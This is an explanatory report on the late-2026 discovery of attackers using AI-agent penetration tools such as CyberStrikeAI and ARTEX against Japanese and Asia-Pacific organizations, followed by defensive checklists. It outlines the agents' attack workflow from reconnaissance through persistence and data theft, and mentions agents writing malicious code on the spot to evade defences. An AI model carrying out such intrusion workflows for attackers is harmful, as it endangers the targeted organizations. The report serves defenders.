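# Defensive checks for Asia-Pacific organizations after the CyberStrikeAI report

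## What the CyberStrikeAI report found

Penetration testing is the practice of attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Testers follow much the same steps as criminals and use many of the same programs, so a good testing tool is nearly always useful to them too. In 2025 and 2026, developers began to build such tools around AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Unlike a conventional scanner, which runs a fixed list of checks, an agent can infer a possible cause from an unexpected error message and try something else.

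On 23 October 2026 TrendAI, the enterprise security business of the Japanese company Trend Micro, published an analysis of three server setups that attackers had used against organizations in Japan. On one of them, an attacker had run CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration testing tool, with 44 AI agents dividing the work. Jungco (2026) recommended checks for security teams across the Asia-Pacific region in *CyberStrikeAI 44 AI Agents Target Japanese Organizations*, an article for the trade publication eSecurity Planet. TrendAI also gave advice.

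### The tool and its 44 agents

A developer in China who goes by Ed1s0nZ created CyberStrikeAI and first published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 November 2025. According to *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, an early study by the internet traffic monitoring firm Team Cymru, the tool combines more than 100 existing security programs. An "orchestration engine" coordinates them, and the user can choose from ready-made testing roles. Because the tool was open source, anyone could download, run and change it.

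*CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) described how the attacker in TrendAI's report used CyberStrikeAI. The work starts with reconnaissance, which means listing everything the target has that an outsider can reach from the internet, known as its attack surface. Agents then look for weaknesses in what is on the list and test whether they are real. If a weakness is real, the workflow can move on to exploitation, which means using it to break in. The next steps include setting up command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs machines already broken into, and persistence, which keeps the attacker's access after the owner restarts a machine or changes a password. The agents then copy data out, and the platform writes a report at the end.

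None of these steps is new, and human teams have always divided them up, but the platform can move from one step to the next without a person and repeat the whole sequence in the same form on the next target. It is easy to read too much into the number 44, which is the number of divisions of labour within one platform, and a single person can start them all.

The platform could also generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argued in mid-October that language had long made Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers, and that AI had now removed that barrier. This is a plausible explanation for some of the autumn's attacks, but a fluent fake login page only helps an attacker who needs to deceive someone, and much of what TrendAI found didn't require deceiving anyone.

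### Earlier use against FortiGate appliances

By October, CyberStrikeAI had already been linked to an attacker. At the start of 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team described an attacker who used AI to target FortiGate appliances, which are firewalls from the American company Fortinet. Like VPN gateways and routers, these firewalls are edge devices, meaning equipment that sits between an internal network and the internet. Amazon shared an internet address that the attacker had used, and Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI running there, along with traffic between that address and FortiGate devices. The Hacker News (2026) described the attacker as a suspected Russian speaker who scanned in bulk for vulnerable appliances.

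The published evidence connects one server to the campaign, but it doesn't show how many of the more than 600 networks Amazon counted were breached with CyberStrikeAI and how many with the attacker's other tools. TechNadu's *CyberStrikeAI Deployed in Over 600 FortiGate Attacks Targeting 55 Countries* went further than this evidence and credited CyberStrikeAI with all of the breaches.

Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, Team Cymru saw 21 internet addresses running the tool, most of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. The firm also judged that the developer, Ed1s0nZ, has some ties to the Chinese government. Its evidence was that Ed1s0nZ had promoted the tool through a project of Knownsec, a Chinese security company that reportedly works for the Ministry of State Security and the army, and had advertised an award from a state-run vulnerability database, then later deleted the mention.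 This evidence is circumstantial, and any such ties would be a poor guide to the nationality of future users, since a suspected Russian speaker was already using the tool by January.

### Three cases, three amounts of AI

TrendAI researchers Bakuei Matsukawa and Joseph C Chen examined the attackers' three setups, which were exposed to the internet. The setups held attack tools, scripts, target lists, results, logs and the operators' command histories. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not Only ARTEX", 2026), the Japanese original of the report, sorts the cases by how much of the work AI did.

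| | Case A: AI-driven | Case B: AI-assisted | Case C: limited AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI did | Agents ran the workflow from reconnaissance to reporting | A language model sped up planning and tool-making for a human who led the attack | AI helped to write the operator's tools and scripts |
| When | A short period in October 2026 | 24 days in August and September 2026 | At least six campaigns, January to October 2026 |
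| Aimed at | At least 19 organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan; the operator also had targets in Taiwan and Hong Kong | AI workflow platforms and inference services; a mapping server | Edge devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha; WebLogic servers |
| What is on record | Validation activity, with a report in a fixed format for each organization | Theft of land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data | Opportunistic attacks by an experienced operator with orderly working habits |

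Unusually, part of the attacker's aim in Case B was to gain access to other people's AI. Running a large language model takes costly computing time, known as inference capacity, and the attacker targeted services that had plenty of it, apparently to use it cheaply. The theft itself was more ordinary. The Hacker News reported that the victim had put a geographic information system, a server for maps and land data, on the internet with its default credentials. Those are the user name and password that a product ships with, and the manual often prints them, so an attacker can try them without a language model.

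The operator in Case C, a person or group, needed even less from AI. The targets were exposed VPN devices and WebLogic servers (WebLogic is Oracle's software for running business applications). The operator got into the edge devices through publicly known vulnerabilities, the devices' own management functions, and credentials stored in configuration files. Case C is by far the longest-running of the cases, and a competent attacker could have run a very similar campaign in 2020.

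In the three cases, more use of AI did not mean more recorded harm. The clearest theft happened where a human was in charge and the password was in the manual. Similarly, TrendAI said, in English wording quoted by The Hacker News, that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Trend Micro said the entry points are still old systems exposed to the internet and faulty settings.

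That description fits these three cases, but it may not cover every attack of this kind. A month later, Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, warned about campaigns in which agents had combined several minor flaws into one serious attack and had written malicious code on the spot to get past defences on the victims' machines. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported the warning. A busy administrator might reasonably put off fixing each of these flaws, so having several of them isn't quite the same as leaving a system unprotected.

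### Why "validated" does not mean "breached"

The figure of 19 organizations is the most likely to mislead after the 44 agents. TrendAI wrote that these organizations "were subjected to validation activity", which means testing whether a suspected flaw in a target can actually be exploited. Scanners raise many false alarms. For example, a server may display the version number of a vulnerable product even though its owner has switched off the vulnerable part or repaired it without changing the number. Testers and attackers therefore both probe the flaw to see how the system responds. A successful probe shows an attacker a way in, but the figure of 19 does not measure how many organizations attackers then broke into or stole from.

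Some of the 19 may have had no exploitable flaw and others may have been fully compromised, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

The server held a report on each of the 19 organizations, all in the same format and with an index of evidence, but the reports don't establish which organizations were successfully hacked. The attacker's own software wrote them, and testing tools commonly report on targets they failed to breach as well as those they breached. TrendAI took the uniform format as a sign that the platform had run a structured process, since a human operator would have left ad hoc notes. The reports are good evidence of that, but an organization would need to check its own logs to find out whether it lost data.

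The figure is still cause for concern. TrendAI counted only organizations it could identify, so its "at least" 19 is a minimum. The platform was also ready to carry out the later stages of an attack, and attackers elsewhere did use it for them. In November, the Russian security company Kaspersky described a campaign against the education sector in several African and Latin American countries in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI after breaking in. According to The Hacker News, they achieved full domain compromise, which means control of the central system that manages an organization's accounts and computers.

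### What TrendAI did not establish

TrendAI had no evidence that the three cases share an operator. The Japanese technology site TECH+, in *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), pointed to Chinese-language features in all three, but these are weak evidence of a single group. Many people write Chinese, including CyberStrikeAI's developer, so some of the Chinese text in Case A could have come with the tool.

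TrendAI also did not learn which AI models the attackers used. A platform like CyberStrikeAI organizes the work, but it needs a language model to decide what to do at each step. This matters because a commercial provider can in principle notice an attacker using its model and close the account, whereas no one can do this if the attacker runs a freely downloadable model on private hardware.

The full geographic reach is also uncertain. Case A had targets in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and the operator of Case C kept lists of WebLogic servers that included organizations in the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia. These discovery lists show that the operator had found the servers, but they don't establish that the operator attacked each one.

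TrendAI could study these three setups because they were open to view. Attackers who secure their servers don't leave such evidence, and they may well be more capable. The three cases are enough to show that AI's role in attacks on Japan varies a great deal, but not which of the three patterns is most common.

### The autumn of 2026 in Japan and South Korea

The title "Not Only ARTEX" refers to a different autonomous AI penetration testing tool, which Japanese readers would have recognized. Four days before TrendAI's report, a Tokyo security firm had tied ARTEX to a run of intrusions at Japanese companies. The firm, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae (2026), had already suspected AI from traces in victims' logs. In *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* ("AI confirmed as the source of many of the recent intrusions"), it examined a server from which attacks had come and found ARTEX in use on it.

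The server targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same line of business, and almost nobody outside Japan. GMO then searched for similar machines and found six more attack servers that used AI and concentrated on Japanese firms. Each focused on different industries. One mainly targeted digital gift services and retail distribution, another insurance and finance, and another online shops, media and logistics. Of all the Japanese companies GMO confirmed as targets, eight had publicly disclosed data leaks in September or October.

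Those eight are the closest either set of findings comes to a count of real victims, because they were on the attackers' target lists and also admitted to leaks. Being on a list and suffering a leak in the same weeks is strong circumstantial evidence, but a little short of proof in each individual case. GMO attributed the incidents to a single group and passed the information it had to law enforcement. The use of one server for each campaign and industry is consistent with a single group, but also with several groups that shared the same tool and habits. GMO itself stressed that it could speak only for what it was able to observe.

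The American security company CrowdStrike reported that an unknown attacker had used ARTEX slightly earlier, in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions that began in late September. GMO inferred that the same methods were now in use against Japan. When GMO published, it was still investigating whether other countries were affected. By 2 November, *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) had reported that researchers had tracked ARTEX well beyond Japan and South Korea.

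Japanese organizations disclosed 607 security incidents in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 594 in all of 2025, according to TrendAI's *Deep Research* pages. The monthly rate was about 36% higher. The count includes incidents of every kind, whether or not they involved AI, and ends before the Case A attacks in October. It also depends on how willing organizations are to disclose incidents. Still, it suggests that Japan was already having a bad year before the 44 agents became known.

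A more direct measure came in mid-November, when The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found around 1,000 suspect servers worldwide since October. JPCERT/CC, the Japanese centre that coordinates responses to computer security incidents, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted tools like ARTEX, which the attackers used to search for weaknesses and steal configuration files. The total is roughly fifty times the 21 addresses that Team Cymru saw in the winter, but that ratio isn't an exact measure of growth because the two counts cover different tools and come from different methods. Even so, they suggest that use of these tools has increased.

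The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and owned it when the attacker in Case A was active. On 26 November ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version because of the misuse, but kept a closed edition that it offers only to businesses whose identity it has verified. By then GitHub users had copied the project more than 1,300 times, and on 30 November The Hacker News found that independent copies were still available to download.

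## What Trend Micro and eSecurity Planet told organizations to check

Copies of CyberStrikeAI were still available in late November, so organizations can't count on the tool disappearing. They can start by securing the old exposed systems and correcting the faulty settings that Trend Micro identified as entry points.

The Hacker News also quoted TrendAI as saying, "What has changed is the ability to try thousands at once". This matters most for neglected systems. An old VPN gateway in a branch office may have escaped attack for years only because no attacker had got round to it. Agents make it easy to try such systems too, so a team needs to check them along with the important ones.

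Most of the specific checks below are inferences from how the attackers worked in TrendAI's three cases, not TrendAI's or eSecurity Planet's wording. The table marks them as inferences.

### Who gave the advice

*TrendAI Research Reinforces Japan's Urgent Cybersecurity Warning as Incidents Surge in 2026* (TrendAI, 2026) came out on 12 October, eleven days before TrendAI's report on the three cases. GMO had not yet published its findings on ARTEX, and the 44 agents were not yet public knowledge. The warning was about the general rise in incidents, so teams shouldn't read it as a response to CyberStrikeAI.

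Two other articles on TrendAI's research pages gave more practical advice. One used the count of 607 Japanese incidents to argue for better protection of public-facing systems, and suggested measures to review first. The other, by Yuya Sato, drew on TrendAI's experience responding to incidents in Japan to discuss web shells, small programs that an attacker plants on a web server to run commands on it from outside.

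The trade press mostly repeated TrendAI's findings. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, repeated the point that old systems and weak security remain central. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) covered GMO's separate investigation six days earlier. These articles brought the findings to more readers but are not further evidence for them.

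Jungco widened the audience to security teams across the Asia-Pacific region. That seems reasonable, since Case A also had targets outside Japan and most of the equipment attacked in Case C is used worldwide. The three cases provide much less evidence of how often attackers use these tools against organizations in, for example, Australia or Indonesia.

Teams can also compare this advice with an official alert from JPCERT/CC, which sells no security products. *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026) covers the same run of intrusions at Japanese organizations.

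### The checks

A company named in the table's second column gave the advice or identified the weakness. Every match between a check and a case is an inference, as is everything in the last column.

| What to check | Who gave it | What it answers | Needs a purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems that outsiders can reach | Trend Micro | Reconnaissance in Case A; lists of WebLogic servers in Case C | No, unless the system needs replacing |
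| Default credentials | Inference | The way into the mapping server in Case B | No |
| Published flaws in edge devices | Inference | A way in, Case C | Usually no, while the manufacturer still supplies updates |
| Management functions open to the internet | Inference | A way in, Case C | No |
| Passwords in configuration files | Inference | A way in, Case C | No |
| AI services that outsiders can use | Inference | The targets in Case B | No |
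| Flaws in public web servers | TrendAI | Attacks on WebLogic servers in Case C | Usually no |
| What an attacker could reach from a web server | TrendAI | The data theft stage in Case A's workflow | Sometimes |
| Detection and recovery | TrendAI | Command and control and persistence in Case A's workflow | Often |
| Logins protected by a password alone | Inference | Fake login pages in Case A | Sometimes |
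| How far back the logs go | Inference | Validation activity in Case A; ten months of campaigns in Case C | Sometimes, for storage |

### Old systems and default passwords

To find old systems, a team needs a list of everything the organization has on the internet. For each system, it should find out who is responsible for it, whether the manufacturer still releases fixes for it, and whether anyone outside the organization needs to reach it. If nobody does, taking the system off the internet is often simpler than fixing it. The agents in Case A begin by compiling a similar list, so they may find servers missing from the organization's own records.

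Default credentials need a separate check because a fully updated server can still have its factory password, and a scan that only compares software versions would miss it. The team has to check every product with a login page, including specialist ones that another department installed. A system for land data, such as the mapping server in Case B, may well belong to planners or surveyors who never deal with the security team.

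Changing a default password on an exposed system may not be enough. In Case B, a new password on the mapping server would not have stopped the attacker from trying the stolen Windows credentials elsewhere. The team also needs to find out whether anyone has already used the default login and, if so, change the other passwords that person could have reached.

### Edge devices and their configuration files

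The operator in Case C could get into edge devices through published flaws, administrator settings pages that outsiders could reach, or passwords the operator already had. Installing updates closes only the first of these routes.

A team should therefore check three things on each device:

- whether it runs a version that the manufacturer still supports and has repaired
- whether its management page opens from an ordinary internet connection
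- whether its configuration file, or a backup of that file, is somewhere an outsider could get it

The last of these is easy to overlook. A configuration file records how a device is set up and may include the passwords or keys that the device uses to connect to other systems. Administrators make copies before an update or when they replace a device, and those copies can remain after the device is gone. Deleting a leaked file doesn't help much, because the attacker can keep using its passwords until someone changes them.

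This check probably matters beyond Case C, because most of the suspect servers The Straits Times reported in November also hosted tools for stealing configuration files.

Of the manufacturers in Case C, Yamaha is the least familiar to readers outside Japan, who know it better for pianos and motorcycles than for routers. Its routers are common in small Japanese offices and shops, many of which have no security staff. A large company that checks only its headquarters could miss the routers at its branches.

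### AI services

Older checklists probably omit the AI services in Case B, such as workflow platforms, which connect language models to other software. A team can check whether any of these services accepts requests from the internet without a login. It can also check who holds the keys to paid AI accounts, whether those accounts have a spending limit, and whether use has risen without an obvious reason.

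A mistake here can leave an organization paying for someone else's computing. It could also expose passwords, a potentially more serious problem, because a workflow platform often stores them for the email, databases and documents it works with. Staff sometimes set up such a platform as an experiment, so it may not appear in the organization's records.

### Web servers and the systems behind them

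TrendAI advises organizations to defend against web shells by dealing with vulnerabilities, limiting the damage from an intrusion, and preparing to detect and recover from one. It recommends the last two because a break-in at a public web server can harm the databases and other systems behind it.

To check the second part, a team can assume that an attacker already controls the web server and work out what the attacker could do next. An online shop's server has to look up products and record orders, but it may not need permission to read every customer record at once or to connect to the accounting system. Administrators often grant broad permissions to save time when they set up a server, then never narrow them.

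This part of the advice would help even if the attacker got in through an unknown flaw. Backups would help too, as long as an attacker who controls the server can't delete them.

### Fake login pages

The platform in Case A could write fake login pages in Japanese, so clumsy wording is no longer a reliable sign of a scam. It is more useful to check whether logging in to email, the VPN or an administrator's account requires something besides a password, such as a physical security key, so that a stolen password is not enough.

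The evidence for this check is weaker than for most of the others, because the activity TrendAI recorded against the 19 organizations was validation. A team with little time has more reason to start with exposed devices and default passwords.

### Logs and signs of intrusion

An organization that fears it was one of the 19 should check whether its web servers and edge devices keep logs, how far back those logs go, and whether it stores copies where an intruder can't erase them.

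TrendAI's dates suggest roughly how long organizations need to keep logs. When it published its report on 23 October, a company with 30 days of logs could have looked for the Case A activity but would have lost its records from August, when Case B began. It would have needed logs from January to look for the earliest campaigns in Case C.

Teams should also check what their security software can recognize. Earlier in 2026, Trend Micro described two campaigns, SHADOW-AETHER-040 and SHADOW-AETHER-064, in which AI agents wrote hacking tools and scripts during the attack. Products that look for known tools have more trouble detecting ones written this way. But the attackers also used familiar programs such as Chisel and Impacket, which those products could still detect.

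In both campaigns the attackers set up tunnels, connections that carry other traffic inside them, and the agent used these to work within the victim's internal network. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* also described agents that explored networks from the inside without a person directing each step. A team that monitors only its internet connection could miss much of this activity. It needs to know whether anyone would notice if a web server suddenly started connecting to staff computers.

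### Order, deadlines and proof

The three cases support a list of checks but don't rank them. TrendAI's report on the first half of 2026, which is separate from its article on the 607 incidents, gives prioritized guidance, divided among the people responsible for security operations, governance and risk management. That division is helpful in a large company, but in a small one the same person may do all three jobs.

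Case B gives organizations some reason to check for default passwords first, because the check takes little effort and leaving them unchanged led to the clearest theft in TrendAI's report. But one case is weak support for a general ranking, and an organization with an unsupported VPN gateway might sensibly start with that.

The advice to look for exposed systems also gives no timeframe. A company could review its edge devices once a year and believe it had followed the advice, but the attacker in Case A tested at least 19 organizations within a short period in October. Teams have to repeat the checks because new systems appear and settings change, but the three cases don't show how often is enough.

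The checks vary widely in how much time and disruption they involve. Changing a password takes minutes. Updating a VPN gateway can cut off all remote workers for an evening. Replacing an old business system can take months, which is often why it hasn't been replaced. Organizations with the oldest equipment may also be the least able to afford new equipment.

It is also easy to tick off a check without having done it well. For several of these checks, the team can test the result directly:

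- **Default passwords:** someone tries the factory password, and the product refuses it.
- **Management pages:** the page doesn't open from a phone that is using its mobile connection.
- **Leaked configuration files:** the passwords in the old file no longer work anywhere.
- **Recovery:** staff restore a backup to a spare machine and the system runs.
- **Detection:** a tester with permission imitates part of an attack, and someone notices.

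Proving that a list of exposed systems is complete is harder, because a team can't easily tell what it has missed. Comparing the list with one compiled by someone outside the team would at least reveal some of the gaps.

Ken Sajo, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, said that AI attacks are still at an early stage and that he expects more sophisticated ones. The checks are a reasonable place to start, but they are based on what attackers did in October 2026 and may not cover what attackers do a year later.

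### Trend Micro's commercial interest

Trend Micro sells products for several of these tasks, including software that finds and ranks an organization's exposed weaknesses and software that detects and responds to intrusions. The Japanese edition of the report appeared on a company page with links to webinars and a security risk diagnosis.

Four days before the report, Trend Micro (2026) announced an initiative worth up to ¥10 billion to strengthen security for individuals and small and medium-sized businesses in Japan. It includes additional access to the AI security functions of Vision One, the company's main platform. This could help organizations that can't afford such tools, and could also bring Trend Micro paying customers later.

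Trend Micro has also argued that defenders need more automation. In *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026), its August analysis of the first half of the year, it said that attacks at "machine speed" were already happening and called for equally fast countermeasures. The argument may be right, but it is also a reason to buy what the company sells.

The October report is more credible on this point because its main finding is less convenient for Trend Micro. If attackers are still looking for easily exploited weaknesses, an organization can fix many of them with the staff and equipment it already has. The finding still partly serves Trend Micro's interests, since the company also sells help with finding those weaknesses. eSecurity Planet has a milder conflict of interest because it publishes buying guides to security products and carries partner content.

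Without buying anything, a team can change default and leaked passwords, block internet access to management pages, take unused systems offline and read the logs it already keeps. Spending is harder to avoid when a manufacturer no longer supports a device, or when the organization wants someone to watch its systems at night. Even then, Trend Micro is one of many suppliers, and its report is not evidence that its products work better than a competitor's.

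## The case for removing known openings first

Most of the measures that need no purchase close an opening before anyone tries it. Some researchers and writers would put this work ahead of everything else. They argue that AI lets attackers try many more openings, but that these are mostly old ones, and closing them blocks both human attackers and AI agents.

### Old weaknesses and a shortage of attackers

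TrendAI's researchers favor removing known openings first because the attackers they studied were still looking for "unlocked doors". THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported similar findings from research released around Black Hat USA, an August security conference, which showed AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already faced. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also found nothing new in the weaknesses that AI-assisted attackers exploited in the autumn.

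In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, Sanabria (2026) uses the 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber to explain why old weaknesses didn't cause more harm earlier. Two criminals had a list of leaked user names and passwords. They paid a programmer to write a script that tried each login on GitHub to see which gave access to private code, and more than 100,000 worked. The pair then listed the organizations these logins belonged to, looked up how popular each one's website was, and sorted the list, which put Uber first.

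The criminals had time to use only one other set of credentials before their arrest. Sanabria calculates that 99.997% of the working logins went unused, though two out of 100,000 would make it 99.998%. The other organizations had done nothing to protect themselves and were spared only because the criminals ran out of time.

Sanabria thinks most ordinary companies have stayed safe because there were too many easy targets and too few criminals. AI agents weaken that protection because they can do the work the two men had no time for. The Uber case is only one breach, and other criminals may have used some of the same leaked passwords. But it illustrates how large the gap between available openings and actual attacks could be.

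Sanabria's newer evidence comes from NorForge, a consulting firm that works on confining AI agents. Its researchers found criminals using Cairn, an open-source tool that uses AI models to work out how to reach a goal the user sets. The criminals had forgotten to secure their copies of Cairn, so the researchers could read their instructions. Cairn found credit cards even though some of the instructions were as crude as "fetch credit cards".

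Cairn failed about 90% of the time. The attacks cost $4.17 per target, or about $50 for each target the criminals got into. Most of the flaws Cairn found were simple, such as interfaces that didn't ask for a login, accounts that anyone could open and that had too many permissions, and websites that let visitors upload a web shell.

*Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, an article by the incident response company Arete, argued that AI improves efficiency but doesn't replace technical skill. Cairn's users had almost no skill and still succeeded. Both findings can be right if a beginner with an AI agent can exploit a careless mistake but breaking into a well-kept system still takes an expert. In that case, fixing careless mistakes would keep out most of the people whom AI has only recently made dangerous.

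Caruana (2026), in *Stop saying AI hacked the system*, was more concerned with who is responsible. He wrote after reports that AI agents had got into a gym's website, the AI platform Hugging Face and non-public information at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In his words, AI "found an unlocked side window and climbed in". He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but complains that the public debate has ignored the systems' owners.

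Caruana also warns small businesses that their size no longer protects them. He argues that attacks are now so cheap that a victim worth only a few hundred dollars can give the attacker a good return. NorForge's figure of $50 per success supports his argument. He recommends a second login factor, encryption and up-to-date software.

Caruana's own examples fit his argument rather badly. He writes that in each case the agent found a previously unknown vulnerability. Owners can close openings they know about, but they can't repair a flaw that nobody has found, and even up-to-date software wouldn't have included a fix. His argument applies much better to the default password in TrendAI's Case B than to the incidents he was writing about.

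Taking a system off the internet does help with undiscovered flaws, though, which is probably the best reason to start by reducing exposure. If outsiders can't reach a management page from the internet, they can't attack it directly from there, whatever is wrong with it, whereas an update can only repair flaws the manufacturer knows about.

### What happens when attempts multiply

A hypothetical example shows how much has to change. Suppose that 2% of organizations have an opening, and that an attacker who tries an organization with an opening always gets in. The attacker picks organizations at random. The number of entries is then:

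entries = attempts × share of organizations with an opening

| Attempts | Share with an opening | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 |

If attempts increase tenfold, the share that succeed has to fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the number of entries at 20. Halving that share would be a major achievement for any country, but it would still leave five times as many entries.

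The calculation is more encouraging for a single organization. Suppose there are 100,000 organizations. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of trying any particular one, and with 10,000 attempts the chance is 10%. The risk to an organization with an opening therefore rises from 1% to 10%, while an organization without one has no risk in either case. This means an organization gains more from closing its opening as attacks increase, even if its neighbours do nothing.

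Fewer openings also make attacks more expensive. At Cairn's price of $4.17 per target, each entry costs an attacker about $209 if 2% of targets have an opening, and about $2,085 if 0.2% do. At $2,085 per entry, an attacker would lose money on the victim Caruana describes, who is worth a few hundred dollars. The price per target could fall, however. Sanabria points out that Cairn's users would have paid less if they had run AI models on their own machines.

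The example also treats each organization as one target, but most have many systems, and an attacker needs to get into only one. If a company has 50 systems on the internet and each has a 2% chance of an opening, the chance that at least one is open is about 64%. If the company takes 40 of them offline, the chance falls to about 18%, even if nobody repairs the other ten. These figures assume that openings are independent, which real ones aren't, because an administrator who makes a mistake on one server has often made it on the next. But the calculation still shows why removing systems can reduce risk more than one might expect.

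Attackers also choose their targets deliberately. The criminals in the Uber case ranked their targets by popularity, and GMO found that the ARTEX campaigns concentrated on particular countries and industries. A targeted company may face many attempts from an attacker who keeps looking after the easy ways in have failed, so closing the obvious openings is only a first step.

The 2% can also rise as attackers improve. An agent that discovers a new flaw, or combines several minor ones as CSIRT Italia described, creates openings in systems whose owners haven't changed anything. AI can therefore raise both numbers in the formula. The case for closing known openings is strongest if AI mainly raises the number of attempts, and most of the attacks in TrendAI's report seemed to fit that pattern.

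The formula also counts every break-in equally. Breaking into a server that holds only a public brochure is much less serious than breaking into one with a million customer records, so a team shouldn't judge its progress by the number of openings alone.

### Making the list

The work starts with a list of everything that outsiders can reach. CrowdStrike, whose consultants review clients' security, includes the following:

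- public websites and applications
- domains and subdomains, including old ones and ones made for testing
- internet addresses and the services that answer on them
- VPN gateways, remote access portals and management pages
- cloud services that people can reach directly from the internet

The interfaces behind smartphone apps belong there too. An app exchanges data with a server through an interface that users never see, so it is easy to leave out. Some of the suspect servers found in the autumn held tools for analysing the internal structure of apps. The Straits Times reported that attackers had probably studied apps in this way and then tried to get in through their interfaces.

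A team can start with the organization's own records, such as domain name bills, internet provider contracts and a list of cloud accounts. It should then search from outside the organization. When a website gets a certificate for encrypted connections, its name normally goes into a public log. Searching those logs can reveal a forgotten test site, and attackers can run the same search.

Test systems deserve particular attention. A developer may copy a live system for a week's work, use a weak password because the copy is temporary, and then leave it running. If the copy contains real customer data, an attacker can steal that data without breaking into the live system.

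Next, the team finds an owner for each system, a named person who can decide to switch it off. CrowdStrike often finds live systems with no owner. Nobody updates them, and nobody removes them for fear that something important will stop working. One crude way to find out who uses a system is to block access for a few hours, after a warning, and see who complains. This works surprisingly well in an ordinary office, but a hospital or a power company would need a safer method.

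### Closing the openings

Software that its manufacturer no longer supports should be removed early. *Top 5 Weakest Security Configurations* describes what the Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, found when it examined its customers' networks from outside in the second half of 2024. Of the devices running unsupported products, 91% had published vulnerabilities. Of those vulnerabilities, 84% were at least two years old, and many were more than 15. Unsupported products don't become safer over time, so the findings are still relevant, though they are now two years old and cover only the nonprofit's customers.

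A company that can't yet replace an old system can still block public internet access to it. Management pages should also be reachable only from the internal network or through a VPN. The Center for Internet Security recommends a VPN for remote desktop connections, file sharing and databases too. Some of the databases it found on the open internet didn't require a user account.

Putting everything behind one VPN gateway leaves a company with fewer devices to watch, but it makes neglecting that gateway riskier. The gateway has to stay reachable from the internet, and the operator in TrendAI's Case C attacked this kind of equipment.

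The best time to replace default credentials is before a product goes online. Each product needs its own password, since an attacker who learns a password shared by 30 routers can get into all of them. Where a product allows it, the team can also switch off the built-in administrator account. The team should check the credentials again after a repair or factory reset, which may restore the default password.

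Removing passwords from configuration files takes more care. A program often needs a password to connect to a database, and developers commonly write it into a file the program reads at startup. The usual alternative is a secrets manager, a protected store that gives the program the password only when it needs it. The team searches its servers, backups and code for passwords, moves each one into the store, and then changes it in case an old copy of the file has leaked.

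Some network devices have to keep passwords or keys in their configuration. The team can encrypt backups of those configurations and limit who can read them.

The team then requires a second factor for every login that people can reach from outside. The Center for Internet Security gives an example from 2024, when criminals using the Akira ransomware exploited a flaw in SonicWall firewalls. In every case that researchers observed, the victim had the second factor switched off. That doesn't prove a second factor would have saved them, because the observation doesn't show how many other firewalls also had it off and came to no harm. A second factor also doesn't protect accounts that programs use, since no person is there to enter a code.

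Finally, someone repeats the scan from outside, on a connection with no special access, because a firewall rule may look correct to the administrator and still have an exception that lets everyone in. CrowdStrike's consultants also check by hand what an attacker could see and do, which helps because scanners miss real vulnerabilities and raise false alarms. The Center for Internet Security warns that passive scans, which rely on information that systems already show to outsiders, often miss vulnerabilities.

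### The problem of incomplete lists

The main objection to removing known openings first is that nobody ever finishes the list of openings. CrowdStrike says it consistently finds that clients have more systems exposed to the internet than their security teams realize. AI has made internal records less reliable too. One client had approved no AI agents but had some running, and another client's inventory of approved AI was off by 400. CrowdStrike sells a product for finding these systems and agents, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but most people who have worked in a large company will find it easy to believe.

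Attackers can run an agent continuously and send it back to the same company next week at little cost. If a colleague puts a server online for ten days, a team that reviews its list every three months could easily miss it, but an attacker could find it with a single well-timed visit.

Defenders can reply that they can scan continuously too and have the easier job. A company only has to find its own systems, and it can use its bills, its cloud accounts and its staff's memories. An attacker has to work out what those systems are from outside. The Center for Internet Security also notifies eligible organizations that give it their internet addresses when it sees software on their networks that may be vulnerable. A company in Asia would probably need to ask its national response centre whether it offers something similar.

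This reply is convincing for systems visibly connected to the company. It is weaker for a website that an outside marketing agency set up under its own name and account, because a scan of the company's addresses and domains won't find it. The company would have to ask the agency or learn about the site from the contract. But an incomplete list is still useful, because each opening the team closes is one fewer for an attacker to find.

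Scanning more often also has limits. If openings appear at random times and the next scan finds them, each goes unnoticed for about half the scan interval on average. That means about 45 days with a scan every three months, three and a half days with a weekly scan, and half a day with a daily one. But if the team then takes three weeks to close an opening, switching from weekly to daily scans reduces the total time it stays open only from about 24.5 days to 21.5.

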